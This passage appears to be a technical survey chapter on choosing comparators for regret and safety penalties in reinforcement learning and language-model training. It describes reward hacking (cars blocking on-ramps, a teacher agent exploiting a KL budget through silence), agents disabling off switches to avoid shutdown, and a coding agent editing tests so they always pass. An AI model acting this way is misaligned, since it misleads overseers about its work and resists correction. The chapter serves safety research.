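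*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. At each step the agent sees an input and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on a typical input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The comparator knows the expected reward of committing and commits only when that reward is positive.

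The inputs don't depend on the agent's actions, so external and policy regret are the same. An irreversible mistake is modeled as a very large loss instead of a trap, and a single careless experiment can cause one. Liaw and Plaut prove that if extreme inputs are so common that the average distance from the typical input is infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret.

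Caution doesn't always keep regret low. Suppose L is 1 and all 100 inputs are at a distance of 100. Committing might earn 1 each time, or it might lose 99. If the agent never commits, it may miss a total of 100, but if it commits even once, it may lose 99. No algorithm can guarantee low regret when inputs keep getting further away as the horizon grows.

Low average regret is possible if the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. The proposed algorithm commits only within a certain distance of the typical input, and only where the evidence hasn't shown that committing is harmful. The permitted distance grows with the horizon, since a longer run can absorb a larger mistake. As with the mentor's guarantee, performance gets much worse as the number of dimensions rises. The method also requires an action that is certain to be harmless, and abstaining may not be harmless for a car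 in moving traffic.

### What a flawed mentor hides

An agent can have low regret relative to a mentor while copying the mentor's bad habits. If the mentor always sends the mouse to the top-left corner, comparing the agent with it hides the wrong goal, just as comparing the agent with a corner-seeking antagonist does. Asking this mentor for help in an unfamiliar maze only confirms that goal. Kosoy's weaker condition on the mentor wouldn't help, because this mentor never takes the best action when the cheese is elsewhere. Similarly, if a mentor has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole period, an agent with zero regret can have the same chance of causing one.

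Goal misgeneralization can also consist of trusting the wrong guide. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit a set of locations in the right order. During training, a partner bot often showed the way, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then introduced an "anti-expert" partner that visited the locations in the worst possible order. An agent that copies this partner has no regret against it, however many penalties it collects. Comparing the agent's reward with that of a policy that follows the correct order would reveal the failure immediately.

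A competent mentor can also look incompetent when tested only in situations the agent has created. Suppose a human driver avoids a crash on 99% of journeys but recovers from only 40% of the skids that an automated driver gets into. If the automated driver also recovers from 40% of its skids, it has no regret relative to a human who takes over mid-skid. But if it skids on every journey, its regret is 0.59 relative to a human who drives from the start.

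The proofs also assume that the agent can't change the mentor's policy. In practice, a mentor who answers hundreds of trivial questions may start approving whatever the agent suggests. The agent's regret against that mentor would then fall even if its own behaviour stayed the same, just as the recommender's external regret fell when it changed its users.

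## Existing policies and base models as comparators

A mentor is one kind of existing policy, and the system in use today is another. Many organisations would accept a replacement for their current system provided it never does worse. Regret against this baseline policy then has to be zero or less in every situation the designer considers possible. In the table of two levels, policy B met this condition and policy A didn't.

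### Both policies in the same world

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider a company or hospital with a log of past decisions. From the log it can estimate how its environment responds to each action, but only within a margin of error, so many different worlds remain possible. The paper's rule is to choose the policy π that maximises

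the smallest value, over all possible worlds w, of V(π, w) − V(baseline, w).

This is minimax regret with the baseline as comparator and possible worlds in place of levels. Keeping the baseline gives a value of 0, so the best policy has a value of at least 0. If the true world is one of the possible worlds, the best policy does at least as well there as the baseline.

The more usual test asks whether the new policy's worst return exceeds the baseline's best. A small example from the paper shows how this test can reject a real improvement. In one well-understood state, the optimal policy earns 1 more than the baseline. In a second state, both policies take the same action, which could be worth either 10 or −10.

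| World | Optimal policy | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared action is good | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| The shared action is bad | −9 | −10 | 1 |

The optimal policy's return is 1 higher than the baseline's in each world. It looks unsafe when the two policies are judged separately, because its worst return of −9 is far below the baseline's best of 10, but those returns come from different worlds. The baseline would fail this usual test against itself, since its own worst return is −10.

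Sometimes only a randomised policy can guarantee an improvement over the baseline. Suppose the baseline earns a reward of 2 in one world and 1 in another. One new policy earns 3 and 1, and a second earns 2 and 2. Each only matches the baseline in one of the worlds, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing between them with a fair coin gains 0.5 on average in both worlds.

Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The problem is hard partly because the worst world has to be both bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. They therefore use an approximation that treats the effects of the baseline's own actions as known exactly. The baseline then earns the same return in every possible world, so the problem becomes one of maximizing worst-case return (maximin return), which is much easier to solve.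 In the example, the approximation removes the uncertainty about the shared action and finds the optimal policy.

Tests of the approximation used a simulated website with customers in different moods and a battery used to buy and sell electricity. With little data, planning as if the estimated model were correct could do much worse than the baseline. The approximation kept the baseline's action where the estimates were poor and changed it where they were good. It gave the largest improvements in the website problem when data were scarce, and did best in most of the battery tests.

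### A budget for experiments

Petrik and colleagues choose a policy once, from a fixed log. A learner that goes on experimenting can't promise to match the baseline at every step, because any experiment may turn out badly. Conservative exploration gives it a budget instead. After every step, the learner must satisfy

learner's total reward ≥ (1 − α) × baseline's total reward,

where α is the fraction the designer is willing to lose. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per step and α is 0.1. If experiments earn nothing in the worst case, the learner can afford one in every ten steps and has to follow the baseline in the other nine. An experiment that earns more than the baseline adds to the budget, so a learner that finds something better can explore faster.

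This budget gives little protection against permanent mistakes. Suppose the learner follows the baseline for 100 steps, earning a reward of 50, and then falls into a trap that gives no reward. It still satisfies the rule for another 11 steps, until 90% of the baseline's total exceeds 50, after which it can never satisfy the rule again. To stay safe, the learner would have to count the whole future loss before experimenting, which requires already knowing where the trap might be.

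### When the evidence points both ways

Often the choice is whether to give someone a treatment, such as a course of job training, and the evidence leaves a range of possible effects. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (Lei, Sahoo and Wager, 2023) studies trials whose participants may not resemble the people the policy will serve. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary records, where people may have received the treatment for unrecorded reasons. In both, the designer sets a limit on how strong the hidden bias could be, and that limit determines the range of effects for people with given characteristics.

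Lei and colleagues derive the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over a given baseline. If the baseline withholds the treatment, the new policy gives it only when the lowest possible effect is at least zero. If the baseline gives the treatment, the new policy withholds it only when the highest possible effect is negative. Jin and colleagues obtain the same rule for the baseline of treating nobody, and explain how to extend their method to other baselines.

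Suppose the average outcome is between 0 and 6 with the treatment and between 1 and 2 without it. The effect is then between −2 and 5.

| Rule | Decision |
|---|---|
| Largest guaranteed gain over treating nobody | Don't treat |
| Largest guaranteed gain over treating everybody | Treat |
| Minimax regret against the better option | Treat, since the regret is at most 2 instead of 5 |
| Maximin outcome | Don't treat, since the worst outcome is 1 instead of 0 |

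The effect of −2 compares the worst treated outcome with the best untreated one. These two extremes can occur together, because the bias may make the treatment look better than it is and the alternative look worse. The same comparison was a mistake in the −9 and 10 example because the extremes there couldn't occur together.

The same evidence therefore supports opposite decisions, depending on what people were already doing. The wider the range, the more decisions depend on the baseline. For a job-training programme, a standard method that ignored hidden bias recommended training nearly everyone. As Jin and colleagues allowed for more bias, their method narrowed the recommendation to people with more education but lower past earnings.

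### Distance from a base model

In work on language models, "reference policy" usually means the base model that training starts from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ base model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the base model's, taken over the policy's own answers. It is zero only if the two give every answer the same probability. The reward usually comes from another model trained on human judgements, and a policy that maximises this reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The KL penalty is meant to limit this.

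A trained model's KL divergence from the base model does not measure its regret relative to that model. Suppose the base model gives two equally good answers half the time each, and the trained model always gives the first. The KL divergence is 0.69, but the regret is zero. Suppose instead that the base model gives a disastrous answer, worth −1,000, one time in a thousand, and training raises this to one time in a hundred. If all other answers are worth 0, the regret is 9, but the KL divergence is about 0.014.

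The two also affect training differently. Subtracting the base model's average reward would change nothing, since it is a constant for each prompt. The KL penalty changes which policy is best. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution:

best probability of an answer ∝ base model's probability × exp(reward / β).

Training with the penalty reweights the probabilities of answers the base model already gives. An answer that the base model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

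Whether the penalty is worth using depends on how reliable the reward is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small models on school mathematics. When another language model judged the answers, a model that began at 37.5% accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. When a fixed rule checked the answers, a smaller model reached 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it. Some developers have therefore dropped the penalty for tasks that a rule can check.

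### Moving the reference

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that researchers have rarely examined which model should serve as the reference, and that it is almost always the initial fine-tuned model. The main alternative is to update the reference during training. Ackermann and colleagues reset it to the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, each reset multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward / β) once more, so i rounds have the same optimum as a single round with the penalty weight cut to β/i. But in their experiments, no fixed weight did as well as resetting. They attribute the difference to the path training takes. Late in each round, the policy settles in a region where small changes hardly affect the reward, and the reward model tends to be more accurate there.

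In summarising Reddit posts, resetting raised one model's win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78% and another's from 54% to 70%. It made no real difference to the model that was already at 82%. Results on general instructions were mixed, and the largest model did worse (49% compared with 53%). *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that a model learning to reason in a new language did substantially worse without resets and the KL penalty. The experiment removed both together, so it can't separate their effects.

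When the aim is safety, updating the comparator is a problem because it can hide a gradual decline. If each version may earn up to 0.01 less than the one before, 50 updates can lower the return by 0.5 even though every version passes the test. A fixed comparator would show the whole decline.

### Reward hacking as regret against a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a base policy to define reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, but does badly on the true reward. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise when the base policy runs. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, and so has positive regret against the base policy under the true reward.

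In one of the paper's examples, a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The true aim is to reduce everyone's travel time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when the cars drive as people do. Cars trained on speed alone learn to block the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how badly this can go. Let r be the correlation, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. Then

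true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The χ² divergence measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. When r is 0.6 and the proxy gain is 1, a χ² of 1.2 guarantees a true gain of at least about 0.2. If χ² is 4, the lower bound on the true gain is −1, and the policy may be hacking. The result covers only policies that do nothing the base policy never does.

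The bound suggests penalising the distance between the states that policies reach as well as the distance between their actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time than the base policy stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. χ² also rises faster than KL as a policy spends more time in states that the base policy rarely visits. If the base policy spends 1% of its time in some state, raising the new policy's share from 10% to 50% multiplies KL by about 11 and χ² by about 30.

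The experiments compared both kinds of penalty in five environments. Each figure is the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for that method. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
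| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every row, training on the proxy alone led to hacking, while training with the χ² penalty produced a policy that beat the base policy. (For a chatbot that answers once, distance in situations and distance in actions are the same.) But beating the base policy can be a low standard. In the pandemic row, the policy with the χ² penalty isn't hacking by this definition because it beats the base policy by about 1, yet it falls 8.5 short of a policy trained on the true reward.

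Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the settings in the earlier experiments were chosen using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. Their method trains against the worst reward function that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They fix the base policy's average reward at the same value under every such function, so maximising the worst-case return is the same as minimising the worst-case regret against the base policy. Their method gave better worst-case returns than the earlier one.

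The correlation covers only situations the base policy enters, so the reward could be arbitrarily bad in any others. In principle, the χ² penalty keeps the agent out of those other situations. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the earlier method still sometimes entered them, because the network that estimates the distance had too little training. Training it for longer made this less frequent.

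### Close to the imitator, far from the person

The base model usually imitates people, whom the designer trusts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping a policy close to the base model doesn't guarantee that it will act much like those people.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives the action a probability of 0.5%. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.005, so the imitation is good. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes that action.

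An optimiser can make this much worse by seeking out situations where the imitator is uncertain. The paper proves it for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. Each hypothesis about the person has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the person will maximise reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the counterpart has about a millionth of the original's weight. The agent can wait for the event and then maximise reward indefinitely, adding about 14 nats to the total KL divergence. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

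Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation could not exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others. With the higher limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, because after several silences Mixtral itself assigned a higher probability to more silence. Lengthening the conversation without raising the limit didn't make silence rarer.

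A divergence of 10 corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. Another model rated the unmodified base model's conversations better than the agent's 85% of the time at the smaller budget and 89% at the larger. The experiment involved only a few runs, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple. The results still suggest that a per-word limit on divergence is the wrong safeguard, because a long conversation averages the divergence from one bad turn over many words.

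Their remedy is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person gives it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. When the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the person. The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator with a practical amount of computation.

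### Faults the baseline already has

A policy that perfectly imitates another also copies its flaws. If the existing policy is a corner-seeking mouse, a new mouse with the same habit has no regret against it, just as it would have none against a corner-seeking mentor. The new mouse also passes any test for "no worse than before".

Under a KL penalty, how much of a base model's fault remains depends on the reward. Suppose the base model flatters the user in 90% of its answers, and candid answers receive the same reward as flattering ones. The best policy under the penalty still flatters 90% of the time. Candid answers would need 2.2β more reward to make up half of all answers, where β is the weight on the penalty. If flattering answers receive β more reward instead, their share rises to 96%.

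Correcting a fault can also look like a loss. A clinic's triage system might handle 20 patients an hour by skipping a check that occasionally matters, while a corrected system handles 18. If the reward is patients per hour, the correction has a regret of 2 and fails the rule. Conservative exploration with α at 0.1 would only just permit it. The designer could penalize missed diagnoses in the reward, but only after noticing the fault.

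A correct reward doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the records suggest that the correction changes patients' health by between −2 and 5, the rule of Lei and colleagues keeps the faulty system, because it puts the burden of proof on the change. This is reasonable if the baseline has a good record, but dangerous if nobody has checked it.

The best argument for comparing against a baseline is that we can find out how well it performs. Petrik and colleagues note that the baseline often generated the logged data, so its actions have the most data. Errors in the model also tend to affect the baseline and the new policy alike, so they largely cancel when one return is subtracted from the other. An optimal policy has usually never been run, so its return has to come from a solver or from one of the flawed substitutes that training programs use.

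If a log contains 10,000 episodes and returns have a standard deviation of 0.4, the baseline's average return has a standard error of only 0.004. But the log probably contains only about one example of a situation that comes up once in 10,000 episodes. To estimate how well the baseline does on the rare levels that expose a proxy goal, the designer would need to rerun it in a simulator.

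## Doing nothing as the comparator

Sometimes the alternative to using an agent is having no agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026) argues that harm should be judged against this alternative, because an agent can fall well short of the optimum and still make things better. Suppose the best possible return is 100 and an agent earns 40. If the return would have been 10 without the agent, the agent has increased it by 30. If the return would have been 95, the agent has reduced it by 55. The agent's regret against the optimum is 60 in both cases.

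Doing nothing is a much less useful comparator for exposing a proxy goal. With no mouse in the maze, nobody eats the cheese and the return is 0. A mouse that runs to the corner and misses the cheese also earns 0, so an audit would find no harm. An adversary would do no better, because the comparator earns 0 in every maze, which makes seeking high regret the same as seeking low return.

### From harm to catastrophe

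Marklund and colleagues define four reference values, each averaged over whatever the designer doesn't yet know.

| Reference value | Whose return it is |
|---|---|
| Best case | The best policy, chosen with full knowledge of the environment and the reward |
| Worst case | The most harmful policy, chosen with the same knowledge |
| Baseline value | The world as it continues from today if nobody deploys the agent |
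| Orthogonal value | A very simple random history of the world, unrelated to what people want |

The baseline value separates help from harm, but it gives no sense of scale. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, though hardly a catastrophe. Measuring the damage on a scale that ends at the worst case would assume a malicious agent, whereas most people who worry about misaligned AI fear an indifferent one. Marklund and colleagues compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is terrible for the animals but better than if people were trying to torture them. They therefore end the scale at the orthogonal value. For η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

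V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

At η = 0 the threshold is the baseline value, and at η = 1 it is the orthogonal value. In between, η is the share of the difference that the agent has eliminated.

The worked example is a 48 × 48 grid that wraps around at the edges. The reward is highest near one randomly placed square and lowest near another. People have already brought the world close to the good square. If nobody deploys an agent, the world has an 80% chance of moving one step closer at each time step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying where people left it would be worth about 4.1, and further progress adds about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8. A history unrelated to the reward is as likely to pass near the bad square as the good one, so the orthogonal value is 0. Performance is therefore 0.5-catastrophic if it is at most about 3.9. Heading straight for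 the good square at every step would earn only slightly more than 8, so an agent in this world can destroy far more value than it can add.

These are all expected values, and an expected value can be high even when there is a small chance of disaster. Suppose a way of building agents has a 90% chance of producing an agent that earns 8 and a 10% chance of producing one that loses everything and earns 0. The average is 7.2, which is not even 0.1-catastrophic.

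### Why a simple world counts as a ruined one

Losing 7.8 points in a grid isn't a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, so Marklund and colleagues use Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, to show that the drop to the orthogonal value can be catastrophic. They imagine a player who has spent a long time building a city to the designer's taste, in a world of a billion cells that can each hold any of 440 kinds of block.

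One simple history of this world fills every cell at random at every moment. The formula for its probability is 12 symbols long in Python. The resulting worlds almost never contain a building. The formula for a distribution that favoured the designer's city would have to describe the city, which would presumably take more than 12 symbols. The same is true of a city the designer detests, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider. The simplest history is therefore very likely to be much worse than the designer's city and much better than the worst case. The orthogonal history only has to mark a point on the scale, so it doesn't matter that no player could scramble a billion cells at once.

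The argument is informal and depends on the programming language. The orthogonal value could be excellent in a language constructed to give the designer's favourite city the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological but leave open whether there is a fundamental reason for simple states to be undesirable in ordinary languages. A designer who wants an empty plot of land is an awkward case even in ordinary languages, because a world made entirely of air is easy to describe.

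The values also depend on the designer's prior. This prior covers the designer's own preferences as well as the environment, because nobody has written those preferences as a reward function yet. Two designers with different priors could disagree about whether the same agent is catastrophic.

### Three ways to do nothing

Researchers working on side effects had studied what "doing nothing" should mean several years earlier. A side effect is a change the task doesn't require, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. It is impractical to list every such change in the reward, so the agent instead maximises

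task reward − β × distance between the current state and a baseline state,

where β is the weight on the penalty. This penalty isn't regret. It measures how much the agent has changed the world, or what the agent could still do there, and some versions charge for improvements as well as damage. But the designer still has to choose a comparator, and a poor choice creates bad incentives in much the same way.

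The simplest baseline is the state the agent started in. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests this baseline in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. So the agent avoids a penalty by taking the sushi off the belt even though its task has nothing to do with sushi, a behaviour the paper calls interference.

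Another option is to compare the current state with how the world would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the task is to save a vase from falling off the belt. The agent gets 1 for the rescue, then loses 0.1 for each step in which the vase is intact when it would otherwise have been broken. If 15 such steps remain, leaving the vase safe gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Putting it back on the belt, so that it breaks after 3 steps, gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The agent therefore scores higher by undoing its own work, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

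Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a stepwise baseline to prevent this. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing for that step. It receives one penalty for moving the vase, and putting the vase back would only add another.

The stepwise baseline has a different weakness. In an example from *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a post by Krakovna under the username Vika (2020), an agent has to open the front door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. To catch delayed effects like this, the method predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing further after each action, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. But it gets this penalty whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open,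 doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Similarly, a car that has already accelerated towards a red light gets no penalty for running over a pedestrian, and would probably be penalised for braking.

| Baseline | Interferes with changes that would happen anyway | Undoes its own useful work | Has a reason to stop delayed harm it set in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
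| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction from the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | No |

The stepwise baseline, like external regret, evaluates the comparator in a situation the agent has already changed. The baseline of inaction from the start is closer to policy regret.

### What the tests found

Both groups also had to decide how to measure the distance between two states. Krakovna and colleagues used relative reachability, the average loss, compared with the baseline, in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. If we ignore how long it takes to reach a state, an agent that could reach 80 of 100 states from the baseline and has lost access to 30 of them gets a penalty of 0.3. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, so it gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, whether the agent broke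 one vase or a hundred.

Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility preservation, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The penalty for an action is the total change, whether up or down, in how well the agent could pursue each goal compared with doing nothing, divided by the sum of the goals' values if it does nothing. Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 4 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 3 and 8 if it acts. The changes are 1 and 2, so the penalty is 3/10 before weighting.

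The penalty counts gains as well as losses in what the agent can do, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If people would switch the agent off when it does nothing, disabling the off switch increases what it can do, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. Turner and colleagues tested this problem and four others in small grid worlds. Their full method, which uses the stepwise baseline, passed all five tests. When the baseline was inaction from the start, the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent interfered with a moving pallet and disabled its off switch.

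A later version of Krakovna and colleagues' paper compared all three baselines under several distance measures. The results for relative reachability mostly followed the same pattern. The agent interfered with the sushi when the baseline was the starting state, and inaction from the start led to offsetting unless the measure ignored reversible changes. Each combination of baseline and measure used the penalty weight that worked best for it, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failures.

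That version recommended the stepwise baseline, but the group changed its mind because of the problem of delayed harm. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) recommend inaction from the start as the baseline. The agent gets a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks, instead of a penalty. In a deterministic world, the bonus for a task is proportional to the smaller of γ^n and γ^m, where n is the number of steps the task would take from the agent's state and m is the number from the baseline state. If the customer would have eaten the sushi, a task that needs the sushi is impossible from the baseline state. The bonus for that task is then 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

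An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with no task to do, some policy would earn a larger total bonus than the baseline policy. The method provably never creates this incentive in a deterministic environment. In the sushi world, an agent without the baseline interfered in every episode, and an agent with it never did. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05. The baseline made no difference to the number of side effects in the other test worlds.

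If the comparator is again inaction from the start, the offsetting problem returns. Vika suggests fixing this in the task reward, by rewarding the agent at every step while the vase is safe instead of once for the rescue. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that many tasks have no finished state to reward, and that an agent which keeps collecting reward after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of completing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the effects of the steps it took to get there, which it may undo. Applying this to tasks without a clear goal state remained an open problem.

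*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports the largest of these tests, which used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Side effects were scored by comparing the final patterns with those that would have evolved naturally. On four tasks, an agent trained with attainable utility preservation and a single auxiliary goal caused about 28%, 75%, 63% and 39% of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused. It earned 11% more reward than the ordinary agent on the fourth task, where new cells kept appearing at random, but less on the third.

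A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state led to fewer side effects on the second and third tasks, where little changed without the agent. On the last task, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. This fits the earlier results for the starting-state baseline, but this penalty also measured distance differently, so the baseline may not be the only cause. When Turner and colleagues made their own penalty too heavy, the agent stopped moving.

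### Newer uses

Later work has applied the do-nothing comparator to other problems. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses attainable utility preservation to discourage an agent from irreversible moves, including preventing its own shutdown or shutting itself down. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also builds on attainable utility preservation, which requires the designer to choose one action as the baseline.

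For an AI agent that sends emails or makes payments, the designer has to specify what doing nothing means. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lets a contract do this. An action has a side effect if it changes designated outside records, such as a ledger or a database, in a way the agent can't immediately and freely reverse. The change is measured against a null action or one that the contract identifies as doing nothing. This makes the comparator definite, but only changes to things the contract lists count. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), work on language-model agents has mostly considered side effects in evaluation, and less in training.

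*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation and the future-task bonus protect only the agent's own options. Turner similarly says in the comments on Vika's post that a vase on the other side of the planet would never show up in the agent's calculations. An agent could therefore ruin things for other people while keeping all its own options open.

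### When doing nothing is harmful

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing. As Krakovna and colleagues note, the stepwise baseline for such a car is always a crash, so spilling coffee on the seats adds no penalty. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help, because the agent may have taken over a car that was already moving. A better baseline would keep following the road, but that requires somebody to supply an existing policy that acts.

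The comparator also leaves out harm by omission. Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, so an agent isn't responsible for bad outcomes that would have happened without it. That seems reasonable for a robot that carries boxes, but much less so for a robot lifeguard, whose job is to prevent such outcomes.

In such cases, the comparison depends heavily on whether "no agent" means that the agent is present but idle or that nobody ever deployed it. Lindner and colleagues observe that the two can differ because an agent's mere presence may influence its surroundings. Suppose a hospital replaces a night nurse, who would have caught 90 emergencies out of 100, with a monitoring system that catches 60. The system catches 60 more than it would if it were idle, but 30 fewer than the nurse would have caught if the hospital had never bought it. Even the second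 comparison requires a guess about what the hospital would have done otherwise, since it might have bought a competitor's system instead of keeping the nurse.

Unpredictable environments also cause problems for penalties that compare states. If small disturbances grow quickly, almost any action leads to a state very different from the one inaction would have produced. A heavy penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a light one may allow real damage. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities of different outcomes, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of two particular histories. Marklund and colleagues' baseline value avoids much of this problem because it is an expected return, so two very different histories count as equal if people value them equally.

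A final problem arises when things are already going badly. Suppose the return would fall from 8 to 2 without an agent, and an agent that could easily have kept it at 8 lets it fall to 3. Its regret against doing nothing is −1, so it counts as beneficial. The definition of catastrophe also stops making sense if the baseline value is below the orthogonal value. With a baseline value of −5 and an orthogonal value of 0, the threshold for 0.5-catastrophic is −2.5, so an agent that improved the return from −5 to −3 would count as 0.5-catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues think the baseline value could be below the orthogonal value only in contrived cases, such as people steadily making their own world worse.

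## When the agent and the comparator are scored with the wrong reward

Regret is the comparator's return minus the agent's, and the same reward function determines both. A flaw in that function therefore affects both returns, whether the comparator is an oracle, a mentor, an existing policy or an idle agent.

Suppose an agent writes programs, and an automatic grader rewards each one by the fraction of tests it passes. On one hard task, the best honest program passes 70% of the tests and earns 0.7. An agent that edits the tests so that they always pass earns 1.0, although its program is useless. The true rewards are 0.7 for the honest program and 0 for tampering.

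| Comparator | Comparator's return | Regret of honest work | Regret of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, scored by the grader | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Honest expert, scored by the grader | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Weak existing policy, scored by the grader | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Idle agent, scored by the grader | 0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Oracle, scored by the true reward | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

When regret is computed from the grader's scores, tampering has 0.3 less regret than honest work against every comparator, because the comparator's return is constant within a level. Giving honest work the lower regret requires a different reward.

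A stronger oracle makes the problem worse. An oracle that considered only honest programs would earn 0.7, and an agent that earned 0.7 honestly would have no regret. A stronger oracle would also try editing the tests and earn 1.0, which would give the same agent a regret of 0.3. If some levels lock the test files and others leave them editable, the honest agent has regret only in the editable levels. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing those levels, where the agent can learn to cheat.

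The minimax regret guarantee assumes a correct reward, and with this grader it requires behavior the designer doesn't want. An acceptable agent's regret can be at most the tolerance, 0.02, in every editable level, however rare those levels are. An agent that tampers with probability q has a regret of 0.3(1 − q) there, so an acceptable agent must tamper at least 93% of the time.

With an honest comparator, negative regret is at least a warning. If an agent beats an honest expert by 0.3, someone should check how it did so. A brilliant program would also have negative regret, so we can't tell from the number alone whether the agent exploited the wrong reward.

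### How often agents cheat

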